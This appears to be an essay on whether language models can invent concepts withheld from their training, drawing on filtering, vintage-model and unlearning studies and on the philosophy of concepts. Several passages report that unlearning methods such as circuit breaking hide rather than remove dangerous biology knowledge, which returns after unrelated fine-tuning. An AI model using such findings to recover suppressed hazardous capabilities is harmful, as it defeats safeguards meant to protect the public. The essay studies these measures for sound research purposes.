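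One option is to train several models, removing more from the data each time, and plot how their scores fall. If scores barely changed without the cross product but collapsed without equal areas, we would know which idea the models had relied on. This is much better than a single result, but it is expensive, because each point on the curve requires a new model. The deletions also don't form a single scale. If each idea can be kept or removed, three ideas give eight versions of the data, and ten give 1,024. The curve would also have no human equivalent, because nobody has taught groups of physicists with different gaps in their education.

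Another reply is to choose concepts with clearer boundaries. Castling in chess would be easy to remove, since little outside chess depends on it. But castling is an arbitrary rule, and a model couldn't work it out from the other rules. Concepts that are easy to remove may often be like this, or like "red and smaller than a microwave", which is too simple to be impressive. The Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm is a better choice, because it solves a real problem and a program can check the answer. A short definition isn't enough, though. The axiom of choice fits in one sentence, but mathematicians were using it long before anyone stated it. Well-chosen small concepts would be good for trying out the method, but success with them would be little evidence that it would work for angular momentum.

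The most convincing reply is to give the model what the historical discoverer had. We know this was enough because somebody made the discovery with it. Researchers have begun to train models only on text from before a chosen date, so this is more than a thought experiment. For angular momentum, the experimenter must still decide who the discoverer was. Newton had Kepler's law and his own laws of motion. Bernoulli and Euler had about sixty years of work that followed the *Principia*, and Rankine had Poinsot's line segments. The experimenter must also decide what counts as discovering it, since a model might prove the equal-area law without ever connecting it with spinning tops.

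The discoverers also had more than books. Euler worked on the motion of ships, and he exchanged letters about a new kind of waterwheel with its inventor, János Segner, who had studied rotating bodies before him. Many other able people read the same books without discovering anything about rotation, so a model that failed once with those books would have done no worse than nearly everyone who read them. The comparison would be fairer if the model had many attempts, but the experimenter would then need to decide how many would match the attempts people made in the eighteenth century.

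### Withholding talk of consciousness

Consciousness would be harder to remove than angular momentum, because it has no agreed formula and people refer to their experiences all day. Susan Schneider, a philosopher, and Edwin Turner, an astrophysicist, have proposed a test for machine consciousness that depends on removing the concept. In Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*, they describe increasingly demanding conversations with a machine. At the lowest level, the tester asks whether the machine thinks of itself as anything more than its physical self. Higher up, the tester sees how the machine handles philosophical questions such as the "hard problem", which is roughly why physical processes come with any experience. At the top level, the tester looks for signs that the machine has invented a concept based on consciousness without relying on human ideas.

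FQxI's *Susan Schneider's Artificial Consciousness Test Featured in Vox* reports that other questions in the test include whether the machine could survive the permanent deletion of its program and how it would feel if its mind switched bodies with someone else's. A chatbot can answer these by imitating people. In a later Scientific American article, Schneider wrote that chatbots have taken in so much human data that their concepts mirror ours, including the concept of consciousness. The test is therefore informative only if the machine's developers have withheld what people say about consciousness from its training data.

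Removing the concept of consciousness from training data would mean withholding much more than philosophy. Deleting "conscious" and "subjective experience" would be easy, but people also talk about experience when they say that a pain is worse at night, that the soup tastes better than it looks, or that they dreamed about their old school. "The coat looked black in the shop, but it's really navy" distinguishes how things seem from how they are, and that distinction is a large part of what a machine would need to invent to arrive at the concept on its own. Ghost stories would have to go because they describe minds without bodies, and so would most prayers for the dead. So would leaflets telling patients that they won't feel anything under anaesthetic and will wake up afterwards, and nearly every novel, because novels describe what it is like to be someone.

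To remove angular momentum, an experimenter could at least keep data on how wheels and planets move and delete what people said about it. Removing consciousness might mean deleting almost any sentence about a person. A machine trained on tide tables, chess games and assembly instructions would have little to copy, but it might also lack the language to describe an experience if it had one. The tester could hardly ask it about switching bodies without first explaining that a mind might be separable from a body, which gives away part of the answer. Only the top level of the test avoids this problem, because the machine has to raise the subject itself.

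The reply about historical discoverers doesn't help much, because consciousness had no discoverer comparable to Euler. Children presumably feel pain before they can talk about it, but they grow up among adults who ask where it hurts. Nobody knows whether a person who had never heard such talk would invent it. So a machine that failed the test after a thorough deletion might still be conscious.

Passing the test might not settle the question either. Bishop's 2018 commentary, *Is Anyone Home?*, describes the test as purely behavioural. Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* imagines a machine called GENIE that matches humans in every intellectual field and talks like one. People might still wonder whether GENIE has experiences, perhaps because its insides are so unlike a brain. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (2020) argues that anyone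 with this worry should also doubt that passing the test shows consciousness. If a machine with the wrong insides could behave intelligently without feeling anything, it might also be able to invent talk about feelings it doesn't have.

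## Experiments that withhold a concept from a language model

Researchers have withheld medicine, the years after 1930 and twenty individual algorithms from language models. All of these are easier to remove than consciousness, but the researchers still had to decide where each removal should stop. Some filtered a topic out of the training data, some used only text from before a chosen date, and others trained a finished model to forget the material.

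### Filtering out a topic

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to make models that anyone could download and modify, but that wouldn't help them make a biological weapon. They trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some models learned from unfiltered text and others from text without documents on dangerous biology.

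To find those documents, the researchers had a language model list the key terms, such as "pathogen", in 24,453 examples from an earlier project. Their strict filter removed every document with at least two terms on the list, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. For a later stage, they also tried passing the documents flagged by the word list to a second program that classified each one by its subject. The word list alone would have removed 9.36 per cent of the documents at that stage, but the second program classified nearly half of those as harmless, which reduced the share removed to 4.96 per cent.

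The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions written by experts. These questions are a poor measure of knowledge, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right. So the researchers dropped any question that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together, and compared the probabilities it gave to each one. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

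But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it. Given the abstract of a biology paper, they did well on questions about it. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the models may have answered some by matching words. They lacked particular facts about viruses, but they probably had the concept of a virus, since the filter kept any document with fewer than two of the listed terms.

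Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from the training data while keeping biology. Their filter worked on tokens, which are words or parts of words, because an article about growing vegetables without soil might mention *E. coli* in only one sentence. A word list can't identify medical tokens well because, as they point out, citing Wittgenstein, "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term depending on context.

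Instead, they used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Another model described what each feature responded to, and they kept 600 features with medical descriptions. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the filter caught all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over all the training data.

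The largest model (1.8 billion parameters), trained on text with the medical tokens replaced by a placeholder, scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology but no worse in other sciences. It predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and was equivalent to cutting the computing power to about a thirtieth. One filtered model answered a question about bone cysts by describing them as "a type of bacteria".

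A simple classifier that used the filtered models' internal activity could tell medical text from other text almost as well as one that used an unfiltered model's, but it struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the filtered models only distinguish words they have been trained on from words they haven't. If so, a model can sort text into medical and non-medical, as someone with a concept of medicine would, without being able to reason about medicine.

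These two studies show that filtering can keep a model from learning most of the facts in a field. They don't show whether a model can form a missing concept, because no model in either study was asked to work out what was missing. That would often have been impossible, since nobody can work out from general biology alone which drug cures an infection. Angular momentum, by contrast, follows from ordinary mechanics.

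### Learning from scattered traces

A classifier can look for text that states medical knowledge, but Rathi and Radford accept that other text may also make a model better at medicine. They give the example of GPT-2, an early language model. Its training documents were in English, but a few contained a French phrase or sentence, and the model learned some basic French from them.

In the experiments by Treutlein and colleagues that Demski mentioned, no single document contained the missing information. In one, from 2024, the researchers trained a model further on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris, in effect by combining many documents. The researchers also found that this was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complicated patterns.

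Rathi and Radford had this work in mind when they compared two ways of filtering tokens. In one, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, placeholders replace the words. They worried that a model that reads the words might learn something about them from the surrounding text. The results fit this worry. When they later trained both kinds of model on medical text, the one that had seen placeholders needed about four times as much text to catch up with an unfiltered model.

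If larger models are better at combining traces, filtering should work less well as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that it worked better, with the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widening as size increased. But their largest model is very small by 2026 standards, and medicine is hard to reconstruct from traces. An article on vegetables reveals much less about *E. coli* than a table of planetary orbits reveals about angular momentum.

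### Training only on old text

An experimenter who trains a model only on text from before a certain date doesn't have to decide which sentences express a concept. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They call it a vintage language model, a phrase they credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans. They chose the date because American copyright on works from 1930 had expired.

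Some later text got into the training data anyway. When the researchers asked the model who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws he had signed, including the National Recovery Act of 1933. Earlier text could explain why it named Roosevelt, who was already governor of New York in 1930, but not why it listed the Act. The model could also give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. The researchers had used a program to look for anachronisms, but later text can still get in if a library records the wrong date for a book or a modern editor adds an introduction to an old one.

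Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a vintage model, TypewriterLM, and tested several others. They asked each model about events from before and after its cutoff. In the table, an answer counts as correct if it added something true to the question's description of the event, even if it got the year wrong. The science questions are easy, school-level multiple choice.

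| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Science questions right | Earlier events known | Later events known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 33.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

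The last column understates how many later events appear in the models' training data. Talkie can recall only about half of the earlier events, though its training data presumably mentions most of them many times. Its training data therefore probably covers more than the 0.9 per cent of later events that it can recall. The three smallest models recall so few earlier events that their failure to recall later ones is almost no evidence that those events are missing from their training data.

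Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, one about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that appear in many volumes over the years. The library can date such a publication by its first volume, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter for text before 1914. This fault would be especially bad for an experiment on physics, because physicists publish in journals, some of which started in the nineteenth century. A single volume from 1920 could contain the answer to a test about gravity, while a stray fact about Roosevelt would not affect the test.

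Modern ideas can also enter a model after its main training. Levine and colleagues had a modern model grade talkie's answers to teach it to hold a conversation, and an earlier version began writing in lists, like a website, after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They took the answers for this stage from old documents and allowed only words found in the source passage, plus a short list of common ones such as "the". A modern model wrote some of the questions, but people checked them.

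### What talkie could do with Python

The text that talkie learned from predates digital computers, so Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn to program. They showed each model a few example functions in Python and asked it to write a new one, giving it 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples.

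In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function, which differs only in having a minus sign in place of a plus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but the idea was not new in 1930. People have used ciphers like this since Roman times, and arithmetic books explain that subtraction undoes addition. Talkie had to apply an old idea in a new notation, and it could copy most of the code from the prompt. With 100 attempts, it could also have found the right change by luck.

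### General relativity by 1911

Levine and colleagues also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind: could a model trained on text up to 1911 discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915? In general relativity, mass and energy curve space and time, and gravity is the effect of this curvature on how things move. Much of what Einstein needed was already in print.

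| Year | Already in print by 1911 |
|---|---|
| 1859 | Urbain Le Verrier reports that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts |
| 1868 | Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces with any number of dimensions |
| 1890 | Loránd Eötvös's first precise evidence that gravity accelerates different materials equally |
| 1900 | Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita's methods for calculating in curved spaces |
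| 1905 | Einstein's special relativity, which covers motion but not gravity |
| 1907 | Einstein's principle that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally |
| 1909 | Hermann Minkowski's treatment of space and time as one four-dimensional whole |
| 1911 | Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight |

A model would still have to connect the physics with the mathematics. Einstein began to do this in 1912, when his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to the work of Riemann and Ricci, and he took three more years to find the right equations. If invention is mostly a matter of combining concepts, this should be an excellent test. Someone who disagrees with that view of invention might object that Einstein had already done much of the conceptual work by 1911, and ask for a model trained only on text up to 1904. That model's success would be more impressive,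 though its failure would be less informative.

Talkie would be a poor candidate even with an earlier cutoff, because its training text is mostly in English. Einstein and Minkowski wrote in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita published their methods in French. Riemann's lecture appeared in English in 1873, but otherwise a model limited to English would have only what British and American writers had reported by 1911. TypewriterLM has the same problem. Its training text also contains little science, since Royal Society papers make up 0.13 per cent of it and nearly all the rest comes from books in Harvard's library.

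*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists some of the other projects. One is Ranke-4B, a set of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Even the 1913 cutoff may be too late for Hassabis's question. That year, Einstein and Grossmann published a draft theory that already contained most of general relativity, including gravity as curved space and time. Its main fault was in the field equations, which describe how matter and energy produce the curvature, so a model that had read the draft would only have to correct those equations.

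Luo and colleagues mention Hassabis's test as a reason to make training data free of leaks. Levine and colleagues raise his question but don't report trying to answer it. If talkie failed to discover general relativity, that would tell us very little about whether language models can be creative, because talkie gets only slightly more than half of the easy science questions right, when guessing would get about a quarter.

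Poor text quality makes the comparison worse. Scanning software reads old print badly, and in one experiment a model trained on its raw output learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on versions people had typed out. Simple corrections raised this to 70 per cent. Equations are probably even harder to scan than prose. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a larger model, comparable to GPT-3 from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could eventually collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would allow a fairer test, but it would still be much weaker than the best modern ones.

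### Deleting knowledge or hiding it

Experimenters can test a modern model by using unlearning, as Yang proposed. This costs far less than training a new model, but the unlearned model may still contain the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity when a chosen topic comes up. At first, both did about equally badly on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers then trained both on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The filtered models still couldn't answer the questions, but the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered. They can't have learned the biology from those articles, which is strong evidence that circuit breaking had hidden it.

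Rathi and Radford found a similar difference for medicine, using another unlearning method. They measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model. Their largest model with placeholders needed thirteen times as much text as the model that had unlearned medicine. They cite Deeb and Roger, among others, for the conclusion that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

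If a model recovers an idea after unlearning, it may have invented the idea again or retrieved knowledge that unlearning had suppressed but not removed. This uncertainty matters more to someone testing invention than to someone who wants a safe product.

### Twenty algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, carried out a version of Yang's proposal. They chose twenty well-known algorithms, or step-by-step methods for solving problems, and three models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. For each combination of model and algorithm, they made the model unlearn the algorithm and then gave the model a programming problem that called for it.

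To make a model unlearn Dijkstra's algorithm, the researchers first took questions such as "What is Dijkstra's algorithm?", replaced the name with a random string, and recorded the model truthfully answering that it didn't know. They then put the name back and trained the model on about 3,000 of these exchanges. In the next stage, the model answered further questions about the algorithm, and another language model judged the answers. Training rewarded an answer only if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. Afterwards, the judge found no sign of the algorithm in 90 to 96 per cent of answers to test questions, depending on the model.

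For the programming problems, the researchers set a time limit that slower methods would exceed. Each model could run code and had up to twenty rounds to correct its mistakes. It had 128 trials without a hint, 128 with a general hint and 128 with the steps explained in words. The table shows how often one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, succeeded on seven of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, steps explained |
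|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman (short codes for common symbols) | 100.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 100.0% | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
| Euclid (greatest common divisor) | 100.0% | 37.5% | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Breadth-first search (fewest steps) | 98.4% | 35.9% | 48.4% | 59.4% |
| Moore's vote (majority item in a list) | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (searching text) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 15.6% | 56.2% |
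| Strassen (multiplying tables of numbers) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

For nine of the twenty algorithms, including the last three in the table, no model ever succeeded without hints. Most of the nine are difficult, and the researchers found that models tended to do worse on algorithms that a website for competitive programmers rated as harder. Strassen's algorithm is weak evidence about unlearning in this model, because the model couldn't use it before unlearning.

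Moore's vote is the exception, because it is one of the easiest to state. It finds the winner in a long list of votes when you know that someone has more than half of them. As you go through the list, you keep track of one candidate and a count. You add one for each vote for your candidate and subtract one for each vote for anyone else. When the count is zero, the next vote gives you a new candidate, with a count of one. With the votes A, B, B, C, B, you start with A, drop to zero at the first B, take B as your candidate, drop to zero at C, and take B again. The method works because each subtraction cancels two votes for different people, and a majority winner's votes can't all be cancelled this way.

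These instructions are simple enough for a child to follow, and the model always succeeded once it had them. But it never found them in 128 attempts, even with a general hint. So a concept with a short definition can still be hard to form. Another model, Gemma-4-12B, passed the tests with a program that picked items at random and checked whether each had a majority. Automatic tests alone would have counted the program as a rediscovery, but the researchers read the accepted programs and rejected it because it can fail on some lists.

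### What the failures show

Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates after unlearning as rough upper limits on what the models could invent. They reason that some knowledge probably remains, and that it can only help. But the unlearning may also have made the models worse at inventing the algorithms.

This is a serious worry because the judge for Dijkstra's algorithm was instructed to withhold the reward if an answer correctly described the central steps, even when these were "presented as a fresh derivation". Training therefore discouraged the model from working out the algorithm, which the programming problem then required. The researchers kept the programming problems out of the unlearning, which should help, but a habit of avoiding certain steps could easily carry over. They also point out that the models did much better once they had the steps. This shows that the models could still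 write the code, but it is weaker evidence that they could still come up with the steps themselves.

Unlearning also did some general damage. Gemma-4-12B solved 82.2 per cent of problems from a mathematics competition before unlearning and an average of 68.0 per cent afterwards. It solved only 45.6 per cent after unlearning one of the hardest algorithms, which is used in data compression to unscramble text.

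Some of the successes are just as hard to interpret. Gemma solved the problems for Dijkstra's algorithm 52.3 per cent of the time before unlearning and 88.3 per cent afterwards. With 128 trials each, the difference is too large to be chance. The judge also still found signs of the algorithm in about a quarter of Gemma's answers to the test questions. The higher success rate after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that Gemma reinvented the algorithm. Perhaps the model had stopped recalling the algorithm and was now reasoning more carefully.

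*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* uses more cautious wording in its revision. The April 2026 abstract said that the researchers removed an algorithm from the model's knowledge, and that the strongest model "successfully reinvents 50% of the algorithms with no hint". The revision tests twenty algorithms instead of ten and uses a Gemma model in place of the Ministral one. The same strongest model still succeeds on half the algorithms without a hint, but the paper now says that the researchers suppress recall, that the models "recover" algorithms, and that the results suggest a limited ability to innovate. The success rate hardly changed, so the researchers mainly changed their interpretation. The later wording is better because the experiment can't distinguish reinvention from incomplete forgetting.

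### Forgetting breadth-first search

It is unclear what a model should lose when it unlearns breadth-first search. The algorithm finds the fewest steps from one point in a network to every other point. On an underground map, you start at one station, list all the stations one stop away, then all the new ones two stops away, and so on. To keep them in order, a program puts each new station at the back of a queue and takes the next one from the front.

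A model that has unlearned breadth-first search still retains knowledge of networks, queues and Dijkstra's algorithm, because the researchers removed each algorithm from a separate copy of the model. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes when links have different lengths, by always visiting the unvisited point nearest the start. If every link has length one, the nearest unvisited point is always the one that was found first, so an ordinary queue is enough and Dijkstra's algorithm becomes breadth-first search.

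The model could therefore recover the missing algorithm by simplifying Dijkstra's, which it still had. That would be good reasoning, but a much smaller achievement than inventing the algorithm without Dijkstra's. Removing Dijkstra's algorithm as well would still leave Prim's, which grows a network outwards in a similar way. Deciding where Yang's forget-closure stops involves the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues dealt with part of this difficulty for Dijkstra's algorithm. Their judge also withheld the reward if the model wrote that breadth-first search has a version for links of different lengths, or that Prim's algorithm can find shortest paths.

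Despite this help, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered breadth-first search less often than Dijkstra's algorithm, possibly because it had unlearned Dijkstra's less completely. After unlearning, it still showed knowledge of Dijkstra's in 28 per cent of its answers, compared with 8 per cent for breadth-first search. The difference in recovery may therefore be due more to the unlearning than to which algorithm is easier to find.

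### Blocking only the name

Zhao and colleagues also tried leaving the model's knowledge intact and preventing it from writing the algorithm's name. Their software blocked any token that would begin the name, a common misspelling of it, or the name of a related algorithm, so the model had to choose another token. They tested this on four models. Two of these, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, were larger than the models in the main experiment.

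Average success fell by 23 percentage points. The relative fall ranged from 19 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter model to 39 per cent for Gemma-4-12B. Some of the fall may have come from the block interfering with ordinary reasoning. For example, the block for Dijkstra's algorithm stopped one model from using tokens that consist only of the capital letters B, D, E, F, K or V, which are useful as labels. But scores on general tests fell by only 4 to 6 points.

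The effect was largest for the harder algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had solved 75 per cent of the problems that call for Pollard's rho, a method for finding factors of large numbers, but it solved none with the name blocked. The same happened with the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the cut with the lowest total weight that splits a network in two. In one attempt, the model considered only cuts that separate a single point from the rest, and so missed lower-weight cuts between larger groups.

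Both algorithms are among the nine that no model recovered after unlearning. For this model at least, blocking the name was enough to cause complete failure, so the failure after unlearning doesn't show that the model had lost the rest of its knowledge of them. But with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, the model still succeeded in 99.2 per cent of trials when the name was blocked and in none after unlearning, so the unlearning must have affected more than the name.

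A model may depend on the name to get from a problem to the method. In Benson-Tilsen's terms, blocking the name made the algorithm less explicit, because the model could no longer apply it to a relevant problem. A person who can't remember what a technique is called might look it up by description, or start to draw the network and recognise it. The larger models did better, and the 27-billion-parameter one still solved 37.5 per cent of the problems for Pollard's rho.

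Some researchers test for new ideas without removing anything from the model. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can solve AI research problems without further training or looking anything up. This avoids the damage that unlearning causes. But a solution published before the model's training ended may be in the training data, so the model could be recalling it even if the problem never mentions the solution's name.

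## What it is to have a concept

Whether Qwen3-4B-Thinking still had the concept of Pollard's rho while the name was blocked depends on what a thinker must know or be able to do to have a concept. Philosophers have given at least four accounts of this.

### Definitions, sorting, inference and community

On the oldest account, a person has a concept if and only if she knows its definition. Water, like smallpox, is a problem for this account, because people in 1750 had the concept of water without knowing that water is H₂O. A defender could say that they knew a simpler definition, such as "the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain". But Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like ours except that a different chemical, XYZ, fills its rivers and falls as rain. XYZ fits this definition, but Putnam held that it isn't water and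 wasn't in 1750 either.

Another account requires a skill instead of knowledge. A person has the concept of an elm if and only if she can tell elms from other things. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. But if he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong, so his word "elm" covered elms and not beeches even though he lacked the skill. The skill isn't enough, either, since a vending machine can tell pound coins from washers but has no concept of money.

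Inferentialists take a sentence's meaning to be what it follows from, what follows from it and what it is incompatible with. *Elenchus* (2026) explains this idea and applies it to building knowledge bases. On this view, a person has a concept if and only if she accepts certain basic inferences that involve it. Christopher Peacocke's standard example, from 1992, is "and". To have this concept, a thinker must find it compelling to infer "Ann left and Bob left" from "Ann left" and "Bob left", and to infer each of those from the combined sentence. She must find these inferences compelling in themselves, not because she has derived them from something else.

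Robert Brandom's version is more social. As *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains, he thinks that asserting something means taking on a commitment, and that understanding an assertion means keeping track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to make it.

Paolo Casalegno imagined a woman called Mary as a counterexample to accounts like Peacocke's. Mary has a disability that prevents her from making any inferences, but she can describe what she sees. She says "The box is red and the book is blue" in the right circumstances. She seems to know what "and" means, although she can't infer from her own sentence that the box is red.

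Putnam's elms suggest a fourth account, which relies on other people. Many people wear gold rings, but only a few can test whether a ring is gold, and everyone else depends on them. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He thought it didn't apply to words like "chair", which have no experts. On this account, a person has the concept of an elm if and only if she uses "elm" to mean what her community means by it and somebody in the community can identify elms.

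Putnam said his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, and concluded that a concept in one person's head doesn't settle what her word covers. Tyler Burge went further in 1979 and argued that other people help determine what a person thinks. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* retells his example of a man who asks his doctor whether he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor says that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, so the man gives up the idea and asks what else might be wrong. He seems to have had a false belief about arthritis rather than a true belief about some ailment of his own.

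Burge then supposed that the same man, with the same body and history, had lived among people who used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. His belief would have been about that wider range, and it would have been true. He would therefore have had a different concept, although nothing inside him was different. Course notes from MIT quote Burge as calling this last step an interpretation of the imagined case. A critic can reject it and say that the man had the same loose idea of arthritis in both places.

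Contact with a community isn't sufficient for having a concept, since a tourist can hear a word all day without learning it. It doesn't seem necessary either. Åsa Wikforss points out in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* that people can share a concept without ever having affected each other. For example, the inhabitants of two islands that have never been in contact could both have the concept of rain.

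### Peter and Stephen

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that it is possible to understand any sentence without accepting it. He tested this on "Every vixen is a vixen", which seems as hard to reject as any sentence could be. The University of Notre Dame's teaching handout *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011) describes the two speakers he imagined.

Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" can be true only if there is at least one F, a view with a long history in logic. He also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes, so he thinks "Every vixen is a vixen" is false. Stephen believes in foxes, but he thinks that applying a vague word to a borderline case yields a statement that is neither true nor false. If some distant ancestor of the fox was a borderline case, he thinks it is neither true nor false that this animal was a vixen. On his logic, "If this animal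 was a vixen, it was a vixen" is then neither true nor false, and so is "Every vixen is a vixen".

Peter and Stephen need not mean anything unusual by "every". Suppose that both are philosophers who have published articles on its logic and insist that they are using the ordinary English word. Other people can follow their arguments and disagree with them. Peter and Stephen also understand "Every seat is taken" as well as anyone else on the train.

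The logician Vann McGee is a real example. In 1985 he published a counterexample to the step from "If A then B" and "A" to "B", which most people would say anyone who understands "if" must accept. Before the 1980 American election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson. Most philosophers think something is wrong with the example, but it would be absurd to say that McGee didn't understand "if".

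Williamson's explanation is that a speaker can be unorthodox at one point if she is orthodox at enough others. No single test question can therefore be compulsory. A test that fails everyone who rejects "Every vixen is a vixen" will fail Peter, who understands the sentence. The question can still provide evidence, because hardly anyone shares Peter's combination of views. Most people who reject the sentence have probably misheard or misunderstood it, and the tester can ask them why they rejected it. A pass mark below 100 per cent would also let Peter through. There could still be a keystone set, a set of questions that only someone who understands the concept would answer correctly throughout. Peter's case doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't show that a person can get everything right without understanding.

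In *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020), Boghossian defends the inferential account. He thinks understanding requires only that an inference seem compelling when a person considers it on its own. Suppose an expert called Vanna decides that "A and B" doesn't always imply "A", because the rule causes trouble in quantum mechanics. She may still feel the pull of the step from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple", just as someone who has measured the lines in an optical illusion still sees one as longer.

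Williamson answered that Vanna could lose even this feeling. She would still remember what it was like, know what other people would say, and be able to argue with them. Boghossian replied that if she can no longer see why anyone finds the step compelling, it isn't clear that she has the same concept of "and" as everyone else. He challenged Williamson to describe a child who masters "and" without ever finding the step appealing.

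Casalegno's Mary comes close to meeting the challenge. Boghossian replies that she lacks an expert's full mastery, and that a similar story would be hard to tell about "if", since nobody can point to an "if" in a scene. He also allows that there may be several ways to master a concept, so that a person must accept one group of inferences or another, but no particular group. This concession is sensible, but it brings him closer to Williamson because it makes each group optional.

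The reply works better for "and" than for "vixen". Someone who thinks that a few young male foxes are vixens may feel no pull towards "Every vixen is female". Yet other people would report his view by saying "He thinks some vixens are male", which treats him as using their word. A tester who agreed with Boghossian would also have to ask Peter how the sentence strikes him before he thinks about his theory, rather than whether it is true.

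Wikforss accepts Williamson's examples but thinks he draws too strong a conclusion from them. Williamson says a competent speaker could believe that some three-year-olds are adults, perhaps because of a theory that toddlers pretend to be eighteen in order to vote. Wikforss agrees, provided the speaker otherwise uses "adult" normally. But if the speaker also called most pensioners children and denied that adults are older than babies, it would be hard to say what he meant by the word. So she thinks understanding depends on many of a person's beliefs together. This seems right, though it doesn't tell a tester how many wrong answers would show a lack of understanding.

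### Plus and quus

Even a perfect score doesn't show which rule someone is following. Saul Kripke made this point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) with an example from arithmetic. Suppose a girl has never added a number as large as 57, and all her answers so far have been correct. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule Kripke called "quus", which gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

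| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 and 31 | 51 | 51 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

There are 57 × 57 ways to choose a first and a second number from 0 to 56, so the girl could answer 3,249 different questions correctly without showing which rule she follows. If a tester asks for 68 + 57 and she says 125, her answer rules out this version of quus, but not one that departs from addition at 1,000 or at a million. Some version of quus will always match addition up to the largest number in the test and differ from it just above that number.

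The odd answers can involve small numbers too. There are 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, so a test that covers 20 of them leaves out 80. If the answer to each of those 80 could be any whole number from 0 to 18, then 19⁸⁰ rules, or about 2 followed by 102 zeros, fit the 20 correct answers, and only one of these rules is addition.

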